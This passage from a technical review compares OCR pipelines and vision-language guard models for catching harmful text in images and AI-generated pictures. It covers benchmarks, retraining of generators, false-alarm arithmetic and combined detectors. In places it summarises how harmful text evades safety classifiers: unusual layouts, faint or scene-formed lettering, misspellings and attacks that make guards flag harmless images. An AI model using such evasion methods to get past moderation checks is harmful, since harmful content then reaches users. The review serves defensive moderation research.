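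On 19% to 25% of questions, the model was right with text or with images, but not with both. When GPT-5.4 received only the relevant pages of the support articles, it scored 3.8 points higher with images, and exactly one of the two inputs led to a right answer on 22.9% of questions. This implies that it was right only with images on about 13% of questions and only with text on about 10%. A moderation system that switched from OCR to images might similarly get some cases wrong that it used to get right, even as its average accuracy improved.

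*Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reading text printed on medical images to find names, dates and other private details. The judging model stayed the same, and its transcript came either from EasyOCR, a free OCR tool, or from its own reading of the image. In a preliminary test, EasyOCR had a word error rate of 29%, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. Yet with GPT-4o as the judge, recall was 98.8% with EasyOCR's text and 99.3% with GPT-4o's own. On a second set with clearer lettering, recall was slightly higher with EasyOCR's text, at 98.5% against 97.7%, and GPT-4o's own reading made the whole process about a third slower.

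The judge could apparently work around most of the damaged words. Its instructions told it to expect OCR errors, and a date with one wrong digit still looks like a date. But a short slur with one wrong letter may be harder to recognise.

### A moderation test on fraudulent videos

The nearest equivalent in moderation is a study of short financial videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou. In *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, Yu (2026) looked for attempts to draw viewers into fraud, such as requests to follow an account or join a private group. An existing OCR pipeline read one frame per second and passed the transcript to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which judged it as text. This method's average recall across four types of request was 69.2%.

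Yu also trained the same model to judge video frames together with the transcript. One version reached an average recall of 67.0% and another 55.0%. A version trained on frames without the transcript did worse than the OCR pipeline on every averaged measure. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model with no special training, reached only 36.7% from the video.

The trained vision model worked with much less detail than the OCR software, so OCR's apparently clear win comes from a test that compares two resolutions as much as two designs. The vision model received 128 frames per video within a budget of about 2.8 million pixels, which leaves about 22,000 pixels per frame, or a square 148 pixels wide. The OCR software worked at a side length of 960 pixels. A caption that is legible at 960 pixels can easily become unreadable at 148.

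Yu's case for adding pixels also has a weak point. About half the requests in the test (37% to 54%, depending on the type) had no revealing words in the transcript, for example because the host only pointed at a button, and Yu reports that the OCR pipeline caught almost none of these. If it caught none, its recall could not exceed 63% for any type, yet the reported average is 69.2%. The near-zero figure must therefore use a stricter criterion than the recall figure, perhaps whether the system could identify the right moment in the video. The pipeline has no direct evidence of a gesture, but it may still flag the video because of other words.

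### Why meme studies give opposite answers

Studies of memes have compared models that receive only the words with models that receive only the picture. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), CLIP classified 63.2% of the Hateful Memes dataset correctly from the text alone and 75.1% from the image alone. The researchers suggest that CLIP could read the words in the picture, and so had the text even in the image-only test.

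*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports the opposite order, with text-only classifiers ahead on both Hateful Memes and a collection of Arabic memes. Its image models included DINOv2 and Swin, which were trained on pictures without captions, and such training does little to teach a model to read. A vision model's score on memes therefore depends heavily on whether its encoder can read, which the label "image-only" does not indicate.

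### Which jobs suit each design

An OCR pipeline is the better starting point for large amounts of clear text, such as chat screenshots and scanned letters. Images take longer to process as documents get longer. In tests by Pottanigari and colleagues, the time per question stayed at about 3 to 4 seconds with text, but rose to about 12 seconds with images of the longest documents. Vision guards can also wrongly flag harmless paperwork. Nvidia's guard flagged an average of 3% of harmless material across three collections, and scanned documents were the main cause, possibly because forms resemble private data.

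A transcript also helps people who review decisions or handle appeals. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) converts memes entirely into text, partly so that researchers can inspect the input for errors and bias. The researchers found wrong words, watermarks and timestamps in the transcripts that came with their dataset. They also had to add a description of each picture, because the extracted words alone usually didn't convey the meme's meaning.

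A vision guard is the better choice for memes and captioned photographs. In the 2026 study with the Arabic memes, the best model given only the words or only the picture scored 0.53 on Hateful Memes (F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes), while one that reasoned about both scored 0.80. KidsNanny's object labels could help with some of these memes, but a list such as "person, dog, sofa" leaves out expressions, gestures and who is doing what to whom.

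A vision guard may also notice that something is wrong with the text. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) gave OCR transcripts of 1,800 pictures to a text-only model that had to check whether a question made sense. The model could find some contradictions in the wording, but it had no direct way to detect blur or a covered area. If someone hides half a slur behind a sticker, the transcript may contain only a harmless fragment, while a vision guard receives an image that includes the sticker and can treat it as suspicious.

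For handwriting and decorative lettering, the choice depends on which system reads the particular style better. Neither design reliably detects words formed by the shapes in a scene.

The number of posts a service checks can matter more to its choice of model than a few points of accuracy. Majumdar and colleagues paid $62.65 to run a version of GPT-5.6 on 4,000 posts with the full policy, or about 1.6 cents per post. In their random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% were harmful, and the model caught 58% of those. At that price, each harmful post caught would cost about a dollar, and checking a million posts a day would cost nearly $16,000 a day. Gemma 4 31B, which an operator can run on its own hardware, scored higher on the same sample, with an F1 of 0.52 against 0.41. A small service that checks a few thousand memes a day could afford either model, but a large platform would have a strong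 reason to use its own hardware and send only some of its pictures to a large model.

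## How well is harmful text caught in images made by AI?

An OCR check can catch most offensive words in AI-made images if the generator spells them correctly. In the best result from *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), such a check flagged 91% of the images. Guard models, which are built to flag harmful content, do much worse when an image misleads or instructs people without showing anything offensive. In *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five guard models caught between 1.6% and 44% of such images.

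### Why the finished image needs its own check

The operator of an image generator can check the prompt before generating an image, but the image can contain words that aren't in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues found that generators often add text that wasn't requested. When asked to write "Newspaper", most of the models they studied also drew a sample newspaper with text in it.

The scene can also change what the words mean. In one of the paper's examples, "yellow fever" on a hospital wall means the disease, but beside people from certain demographic groups it can suggest a sexual preference. The prompt may describe only part of the scene, and the generator fills in the rest, which can include who appears in it.

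Developers built many of the filters that check finished images when generators could barely write a legible word, and designed them to find nudity and violence. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) notes that safety tests still rarely cover the words a generator writes, although writing is now a standard ability of image models.

### Testing generators with offensive words

Kumar and colleagues built a test called ToxicBench from 218 prompt templates, each with a gap for a word. One template is a request for a little panda holding a sign. The researchers took 2,954 English slurs from two public lists to fill the gaps, and kept the 437 that Detoxify, an open text classifier, scored above 0.9. They used 337 of these words for training and the other 100 for testing, which gave 21,800 test prompts.

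Each offensive word also has a harmless counterpart. GPT-4 proposed replacements that were close in meaning and spelling, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". The researchers checked the replacements with Detoxify and returned any flagged ones to GPT-4 until none were flagged.

The researchers then generated images with five models and checked them in three ways. In one, EasyOCR transcribed the text and Detoxify scored the transcript. In the other two, image filters classified the images directly. The spelling score in the table is a character-level F1, which combines the share of transcribed characters that belong to the requested word with the share of the word's characters that appear in the transcript.

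| Generator | Spelling score for offensive words | Flagged by OCR and Detoxify | Flagged by Stable Diffusion safety checker | Flagged by Multiheaded Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 97.4 | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.6 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 84.4 | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Infinity | 76.1 | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| SDXL | 42.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

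The OCR check did better on generators that spelled better, so some of its misses are probably images in which the generator wrote nonsense. The 50% miss rate for SDXL therefore probably overstates how much harm got through. Kumar and colleagues did not have people judge which images contained a readable slur. However, they do show images from Stable Diffusion 3 in which a person can recognise the word but its transcript scored below 0.1. A single wrong letter from either the generator or the OCR software can cause this.

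The choice of words also made the test easier, because it included only words that Detoxify flags when they are typed correctly. This left out about 85% of the original lists, including any slurs that Detoxify doesn't recognise, and a live system would have to deal with those too. The researchers don't report a false positive rate for images with harmless words.

The five generators date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures describe older models. Newer generators spell much better, which should help an OCR check when the text is laid out normally. *TYPO* (2026), an attack paper, reports that OCR followed by Llama Guard missed 9% of harmful images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 when the text was laid out plainly, and up to 81% when the layout was unusual but still readable to people.

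### Can retraining stop a generator writing slurs?

Kumar and colleagues also tested three existing ways of making the generator itself safer. AURA weakens neurons that respond to toxic text. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, to treat unsafe prompts like safe ones. ESD retrains the model to avoid unwanted concepts. The researchers could apply ESD only to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could hardly write coherent text even before the retraining.

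The paper's own method retrains a copy of the text encoder on pairs of prompts, until the copy turns a prompt containing "scumbag" into nearly the same numbers that the original encoder gives for that prompt with "stuff bag" instead. The training included none of the 100 test words, so any change in how the model writes them is evidence that the method works on unfamiliar slurs.

The table shows the spelling score before and after each method, and how many single-character changes separate the written word from the requested one.

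| Method | Harmless words, spelling score | Offensive words, spelling score | Harmless words, added changes | Offensive words, added changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| ESD (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 | 2.10 | 3.30 |
| Retrained text encoder | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 | 0.75 | 2.05 |

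AURA and Safe-CLIP damaged harmless and offensive words about equally. Kumar and colleagues say that their own method reduced offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. This is true of the last two columns, but the spelling scores fell more for harmless words (30 points) than for offensive ones (23.5). By that measure, Safe-CLIP did better on both harmless and offensive words.

The two measures differ partly because they treat extra text differently. If a generator asked for "umbrella" writes "umbrella shop open", only eight of the 16 letters belong to the requested word, so the spelling score falls to 67. The other measure compares the request with each short run of words in the transcript and keeps the closest match, so it counts no error. The retrained model may therefore have written many harmless words correctly but added extra text around them.

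That would be better than misspelling them, but it would still spoil a poster or a birthday card. The training objective has no term that keeps harmless prompts unchanged, which may be why they suffered. After training, offensive words had a higher spelling score than harmless ones in eight of the 13 training settings listed.

Neither measure counts how many images still contained a readable slur, which is the number that matters most to an operator. Both also rely on EasyOCR, so a word that people can read but EasyOCR can't would count as a success. The researchers show one obscene phrase that is still easy to recognise after retraining.

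Retraining the encoder also doesn't suit every generator, because the method works on CLIP text encoders and doesn't directly apply to newer designs such as Infinity. For FLUX, which spelled text most accurately of the five generators, AURA reduced the score for offensive words only from 97.4 to 95.8.

### Images that passed every service

ToxicBench covers only harmful words. In their October 2026 study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested moderation on a mix of harmful scenes and harmful text. They used five open models to generate images from ordinary news captions and five kinds of harmful prompts. People then rated 1,500 of the images at least four times each. The table gives each service's recall, then its precision. Rekognition is Amazon's image analysis service.

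| Harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how well text in images is read, because violence and sexual content are usually visible in the scene. Hate speech depends on words more often, but the researchers give no separate results for images with text.

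ShieldGemma 2 caught the most hate speech, but it must also have wrongly flagged more than a third of the images that people did not rate as hateful. Its precision was 22.4%, and people rated about one image in six as hateful. OpenAI's low recall has different causes in different categories. Its scores separated self-harm images from the rest very well, with an AUC of 0.95, so a threshold below the 0.5 used in the test would catch many more of them. For hate speech, the AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing, so changing the threshold would not help.

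Some harmful images passed all three services. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show examples from every category, including images with recognisable references to hate groups and clear depictions of self-injury. They chose examples with high automated quality scores and don't say how many images passed in total, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

A few of the hateful examples contain explicit words, some of them misspelt, distorted or at an awkward angle. The researchers suggest that this lettering may have kept the services from recognising part of the harm, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma 2 have no hate category for images, so they could have let correctly spelled words through too. Correcting the lettering in the same images and resubmitting them would show how much the errors mattered.

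### Harm without shocking content

The images in *FVH-Bench* look like ordinary documents, screens and posters. In one, a hospital-style handout advises people with potentially serious symptoms to monitor themselves at home. In another, a laboratory certificate marks water as passing although the measurements it lists exceed the limits. A third shows a trading app that demands a payment before releasing the user's money.

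Zhu and colleagues wrote 669 requests for images containing harmful text and sent them to 11 current image generators. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. The researchers then tested detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same general types.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
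|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with separate conditions | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

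ShieldGemma 2 performed close to chance, flagging harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, even though the researchers had given it a policy that covered these harms.

The best results came from the researchers' own method, which breaks the decision into conditions. For a suspected false document, the model checks whether the image presents something as evidence, whether anything visible suggests fabrication, and whether the image could pass as usable proof. It also checks for an exception, such as a prominent label marking the document as a specimen. The method repeats this for four other ways an image can support harm, including fake interfaces and false claims of authority.

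If the first answer is "safe", the model checks the image again, up to two more times, and a separate request verifies any harm it finds. This averages 1.57 requests per image. Under the general policy, the model checks each image only once, so some of the improvement may come from the extra checks rather than the conditions.

The extra looks can only change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", so they may raise the false-alarm rate. With 200 harmless images, a measured false-alarm rate of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. The harmless images were also easy ones, such as paper-folding instructions, a library search page and a comparison of ceramic mugs, all made by GPT Image 2. A harder test would use real medical leaflets and bank notices, and posters that warn about fraud.

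Of the aspects of image quality measured in this benchmark, the quality of text and data correlated most strongly with how fully an image realised the requested harm (0.44 after adjusting for the generator and the prompt). But the researchers don't report recall separately for images whose harm depends on text. They also didn't test an OCR pipeline or ask the guards for transcripts, so it is unclear whether the guards missed images because they misread the words or because they read them correctly but classified the image as harmless.

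A transcript would probably be enough to catch the dangerous advice in the hospital handout, but it would be less useful where the design makes a false claim convincing. Five people compared 100 of the generated images with plain-text versions of the same requests, and judged that the images served the harmful purpose better in all five groups. The gap was largest for false evidence and fake interfaces, where a seal or a familiar screen layout makes the words more believable.

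### Checking the prompt, the image or the generator

Checking the prompt is the cheapest option because it can stop a request before the operator pays to generate an image. The prompt can also reveal a purpose that the image conceals. Llama Guard 4 caught 73 of the 500 harmful images in *FVH-Bench* when given only the images and 215 when also given the prompts. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on the prompts alone, so the images may have contributed little to the higher figure. A social platform can't check prompts because it receives the image without the prompt.

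OCR on the finished image works wherever the image came from, and it can catch words that the generator added unasked. The text must be legible and a classifier must recognise the harm, so a false statement in polite language can get through. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tested three prompt filters and three image filters on this problem, and all six caught few cases. The paper instead proposes having the model check whether a claim is true before drawing it.

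People who download a model and run it themselves can switch off separate filters, so only changing the generator, of the three approaches, can protect such a model. A user with a copy of the original text encoder could still undo the change by restoring it. *Patronus* (2025) tries to prevent this kind of removal by building the output filter into the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final pixels.

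A more selective change might do less damage to harmless text than retraining the whole encoder. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite the toxic words in a prompt, then giving the new version only to the layers that generate text in the image. The rest of the image stays the same. However, the method depends on detecting toxic words in the prompt, so, like a prompt filter, it misses any that the generator adds itself.

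An operator that runs its own service can combine a prompt check with OCR on the output. ToxicBench can't measure how much the OCR check would add, because every test prompt already contains a word that Detoxify flags. The operator can measure this on its own traffic by counting the images that OCR flags after their prompts have passed. If OCR flags 60 of 100,000 images whose prompts passed, and reviewers find 45 of them harmful, the OCR check has caught 45 images that would otherwise have reached users, with 15 false alarms.

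## What makes detection more reliable, and what does it cost in false alarms?

Most ways of catching more harmful text also flag more harmless images. Li and colleagues measured both effects in two experiments with SmuggleBench, their collection of disguised messages. Step-by-step instructions cut one model's miss rate from 90.4% to 83.2% but raised its false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%. Fine-tuning a smaller model cut its miss rate from 95.0% to 13.5% and raised its false positive rate from 1.6% to 8.2%.

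### Asking the model to look harder

The first experiment used the largest Qwen3-VL model. The standard prompt asked it to transcribe any text and then give a verdict. The longer prompt told it to look for odd textures and tiny details, transcribe everything, search the text for coded or hidden meanings, and only then decide.

The longer prompt helped most with messages broken up as visual puzzles, where misses fell from 91% to 76%. It made no difference to words formed by the shapes of a scene, which the model still missed 99% of the time. On handwriting, the model flagged 7 percentage points more of the harmful pictures but transcribed slightly fewer of the messages. Some of the extra detections therefore probably came from the model flagging pictures more readily rather than reading them better, which would also explain the extra false alarms.

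Reasoning can't make up for words in an image that the model failed to read. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that reasons before its verdict with one that gives only a label. The image made up 47% of the input but received about 6% of the reasoning guard's attention when it reached its verdict. Low attention doesn't prove that the guard ignored the image. The label-only guard was also more accurate overall and about 150 times faster. On images, the label-only guard's weakness was false alarms rather than misses.

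### Did fine-tuning teach the model to read?

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues combined the 1,700 harmful pictures with 1,700 harmless ones from the open web. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half and tested it on the other half. Its miss rate fell by 81.5 percentage points, but its text extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%.

After training, the model flagged 86.5% of the harmful pictures, so it must have flagged at least 51.6% without transcribing the whole message. The gap was widest for words formed by a scene, where it was at least 75.6%:

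| Type of text | Miss rate | Text extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faint | 99.0% → 24.5% | 3.1% → 4.6% |
| Handwritten | 87.5% → 5.8% | 24.0% → 29.3% |
| Very small | 98.1% → 2.4% | 26.5% → 44.6% |
| Formed by a scene | 97.0% → 15.4% | 0.0% → 9.0% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 97.6% → 4.8% | 59.5% → 72.6% |

The researchers infer that the model mainly learned the style of the harmful pictures. The test made this easy because they had produced all the faint text with one automated process and all the scene illusions with another, so pictures from the same process appeared in both halves. They had not matched the harmless pictures to these styles, so a model could score well by treating a speckled patch or a strangely textured forest as a sign of harm.

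Partial reading may explain some of the gap. A message counts as unread if even one character is wrong, but a model that recognised half of a threat could reasonably flag it. The model may also have learned to flag the style of the text. Testing harmless sentences in the same styles would separate the two explanations. If the model flags a faint "The green umbrella is by the door" as often as a faint threat, it has learned the style.

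A detector of suspicious styles could still be useful for scene illusions, since few people have an innocent reason to hide text in a picture of a scene. But people use handwriting and small print every day. The fine-tuned model flagged 94% of the harmful handwritten images but fully transcribed only 29% of the messages, so it may be reacting partly to the handwriting itself and might also flag many harmless notes, such as shopping lists.

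Training on closely matched safe and harmful examples should make such shortcuts less useful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for text, reports the opposite shortcut after 19,033 borderline replies were relabelled as safe. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. Every safe example was then paired with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. The equivalent for images would be two notes in the same handwriting, only one of which contains a threat.

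Training can also improve how well a model reads text. Standard fine-tuning raised one model's transcription score from 26.5 to 72.5 out of 100 on hidden text that Peng and colleagues collected from a live moderation system. But its score on questions about ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 64.7, a serious loss for a moderation model that also has to check screenshots.

The researchers' own training method scored 88.6 on the hidden text and kept the document score at 93.0. The model transcribes the original picture while a frozen copy of the model also receives a shrunken picture and the correct transcript. Training moves the model's probabilities for each next piece of text towards the copy's. The method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on InternVL3.5-8B, but on the small Ministral 3-3B it scored 12.5, against 48.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. All the test pictures contained hidden text, so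 these scores don't measure how often a retrained model would report text that isn't there.

### What the percentages mean for a million pictures

Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are harmless. The table applies the SmuggleBench rates to these pictures.

| Model | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
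| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard prompt | 960 | 14,850 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, step-by-step prompt | 1,680 | 41,580 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning | 500 | 15,840 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 8,650 | 81,180 | 9.6% |

Fine-tuning added 65,340 false alarms but improved precision, because correct flags rose 17-fold while false ones rose about fivefold. It added about eight false alarms for each additional harmful picture caught, whereas the step-by-step prompt added about 37 and lowered precision.

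Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the harm. In this example, fine-tuning is an improvement if missing a harmful picture is more than eight times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. If only 0.1% of pictures are harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 81 times as bad.

The general formula is

precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of pictures that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. With *p* at 1% and *r* at 86.5%, *f* would have to fall to about 0.87% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for 90% of them to be correct. The measured 8.2% is far above either figure. It comes from about 850 harmless test pictures, so the true rate on similar pictures could be anywhere from about 6% to 10%.

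The example also assumes that all the harmful pictures are as well disguised as those in SmuggleBench. On a real platform, many would be plain screenshots and memes that a model can already catch. Fine-tuning would then add fewer correct flags but about the same number of false ones.

False alarms are also a problem in moderating typed text when harmful content is rare. In *SITO* (2026), a commercial text-safety service caught 88.6% of harmful English cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 41% of its flags would be correct.

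### Harmless pictures that contain harmful words

A moderation system that judges only the words in an image can raise more false alarms as it gets better at reading them, because it catches more posts that quote banned text for legitimate reasons. Suppose a platform bans the sentence "The green umbrella is by the door". A news outlet might post a screenshot of it to report on its author, a teacher might put it on a slide about banned speech, and a victim of harassment might reply with a screenshot of the message and the words "Look what he sent me".

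Chat screenshots are probably particularly hard to moderate. The service tested in *SITO* wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 1.0% of harmless single messages. It also missed more harm in conversations. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead of the rule they were given. They flagged harmless text with positive wording or wording about events, and blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure.

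Whether a post is harmful can depend heavily on context. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Majumdar et al., 2026), annotators judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, so they disagreed with about one decision in six. The paper examined 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled but most annotators considered safe. These included film stills, album covers and body art that resembled self-harm, as well as replies that the annotators had read without the rest of the thread. Bluesky may have been right about some of those replies, since a reply that looks harmless alone can be abusive in its conversation.

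A moderator should receive the picture along with its caption, the post it replies to and any text the user added. The policy also has to state whether quoting, reporting and teaching are allowed. The test set should include many such cases, because a low false positive rate on holiday photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on screenshots of abuse. KidsNanny, for example, wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 harmless pictures whose safety depended mainly on their text.

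### What human review can and can't fix

Human reviewers can catch false alarms before a platform removes a user's post. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which compared people with multimodal models on brand safety, found that people were more accurate, especially on complex cases. It suggests using a model as a first filter and having people check what the model flags.

The filter determines how many pictures people have to review. In the example of a million pictures, the fine-tuned model produces 89,830 flags. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 750 hours, compared with about 136 hours for the flags it produced before fine-tuning. A platform that can't review them all could start with the highest-scoring pictures, but it would need a rule for the rest. Removing the rest automatically would harm innocent users, and leaving them up would lose much of the improvement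 in recall.

Reviewing flagged pictures can't recover the ones that the filter missed. Bluesky's moderators usually see only posts that somebody has reported or a system has surfaced. In a random sample, annotators found ten posts with harm of the kind that Bluesky labels automatically. Bluesky had labelled six and missed four, but ten posts are too few to estimate recall reliably.

To find misses, a platform also has to review a random sample of unflagged pictures. In the example, 1,350 harmful pictures would remain among the 910,170 unflagged ones after fine-tuning, or about one in 670, so reviewers would have to check roughly 6,700 pictures to find ten harmful ones. User reports can reveal misses with less review work, but they over-represent posts that many people see and dislike.

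Reviewers make mistakes too, as when one left up the Holocaust denial meme in 2023. Attackers can also exploit false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can deliberately make guard models reject harmless pictures, which reviewers would then have to check as well.

### Combining an OCR pipeline with a vision guard

An operator can run an OCR pipeline and a vision guard on every picture and flag it if either one objects. Suppose the OCR pipeline misses 20% of harmful pictures and the guard misses 30%. If their errors are independent, they both miss

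0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6% of harmful pictures. With false positive rates of 5% and 4%, the share of harmless pictures that at least one of them flags is

1 − (0.95 × 0.96) = 0.088

or 8.8%.

Whether the errors are independent matters much more for misses than for false alarms here. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that, however the errors are related, the combined false positive rate lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates, which is between 5% and 9% in this example. The combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and at 20% the guard would catch nothing extra and only add false alarms.

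The two systems often fail on the same pictures because both have to read the words. Suppose that 15% of harmful pictures contain lettering that neither can read, and that their errors on the other 85% are independent. To keep the same overall miss rates, the OCR pipeline must miss 5.9% of those readable pictures and the guard 17.6%. The combined miss rate is then

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 × 0.176 = 0.159

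or 15.9%, more than two and a half times the figure for independent errors. The table shows the results for the same million pictures. For simplicity, it treats false alarms as independent throughout.

| Rule | Harmful pictures flagged, of 10,000 | Harmless pictures flagged, of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OCR pipeline alone | 8,000 | 49,500 |
| Vision guard alone | 7,000 | 39,600 |
| Either one, independent misses | 9,400 | 87,120 |
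| Either one, 15% unreadable to both | 8,410 | 87,120 |
| Both must agree, independent misses | 5,600 | 1,980 |

Adding the guard to the OCR pipeline adds 37,620 false alarms, whether or not the two systems' misses are independent. If the misses are independent, the combination catches 1,400 more harmful pictures, with about 27 added false alarms for each. With the shared failures, it catches only about 410 more, with about 90 added false alarms for each.

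An operator can check whether the guard and the OCR pipeline tend to miss the same pictures by running the guard on harmful pictures that the pipeline missed. If their errors were independent, the guard would catch 70% of these, the same share it catches of all harmful pictures. In the example with shared failures, it would catch about 21%.

The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. Peng and colleagues' results on hidden text give a more direct estimate. Of 1,076 pictures, GPT-6 Astra had any success on 129, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 260 and Claude Opus 5 on 332. Even if no two models had succeeded on the same picture, all three would have failed on 355, a third of the total. Another model had already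 failed on these pictures, so the overlap in ordinary traffic should be smaller.

Pairing a vision guard with conventional OCR software probably works better than pairing it with a second vision-language model. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that five vision-language models made errors on Ancient Greek and Arabic printed books that conventional OCR software did not, such as endless repetition and text in the wrong script. When the researchers altered characters in the books, every vision-language model deviated more from the printed text than the conventional systems did. A conventional system may therefore preserve a deliberately misspelt slur that a vision-language model corrects. The study covers printed editions, so this advantage may not extend to messy handwriting.

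Adding more detectors brings diminishing returns. *Online Shift Detection* tested three classifiers that detect changes in the material reaching a safety system. The best one detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and all three detected 48. The researchers did not adjust the thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate constant, so the gain from adding a second classifier may be overstated. An operator that wants two detectors to raise false alarms on at most 5% of harmless pictures combined can limit each to 2.5%, but each will then miss more harmful ones.

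The operator could also remove a picture automatically when both systems flag it and send it to a person when only one does. In the table, 74% of the pictures that both systems flag are harmful. But a news screenshot that quotes a slur would probably trigger both systems, and in the worst case the OCR pipeline would flag all 39,600 of the harmless pictures that the guard flags. Only about 12% of the pictures that both flag would then be harmful, far too few for automatic removal.

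### Checking a picture at several sizes

Different resolutions can reveal different words in the same picture. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested this with 300 pictures in which one text has sharp outlines and another, in the same place, consists of soft shading. People read both texts in 96% of the full-size pictures. The six models behaved very differently at the two sizes:

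| Picture size | Sharp text read exactly | Soft text read exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | 80.3% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 93.7% to 100% |

A moderator that checked only one size would therefore miss almost all of one text. Telling the models about the second text didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then returned an average of 1.99 texts per full-size picture, but it usually invented the second. A moderator that acted on invented text could flag a picture for words that aren't there.

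Results on real hidden text are less predictable. When Peng and colleagues shrank each picture to an eighth of its width and height, Gemini 3.1 Pro's transcription score rose from 18.2 to 27.9, while the scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra hardly changed. Shrinking the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini's score to 44.9 but halved Claude's. In earlier tests, blurring and contrast enhancement also helped some models but caused more false alarms.

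Sending a small copy of the image along with the original raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 59.0, but lowered its score on questions about diagrams from 86.7 to 52.4. An operator should therefore probably check the two versions in separate requests.

Small print, by contrast, needs to be enlarged. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked models 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending an overview with up to nine enlarged tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Letting the model first choose a region to enlarge gave similar accuracy with about 40% of the image tokens. This second method may work less well in moderation, because each question specified what to look for, whereas a moderator doesn't know whether there is a hidden message or where it might be.

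None of these tests measured false alarms in moderation, and every extra size gives the guard another chance to raise one.

### Sending unreadable text to a person

A system that can't read some text can send the picture to a reviewer instead of approving it, but only if it detects the failure. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that models answered correctly from tiles of a photograph but not from the whole photograph. The two Claude models expressed uncertainty or gave low confidence in 91% and 95% of these cases, but the two Gemini models did so in only 52% and 57%.

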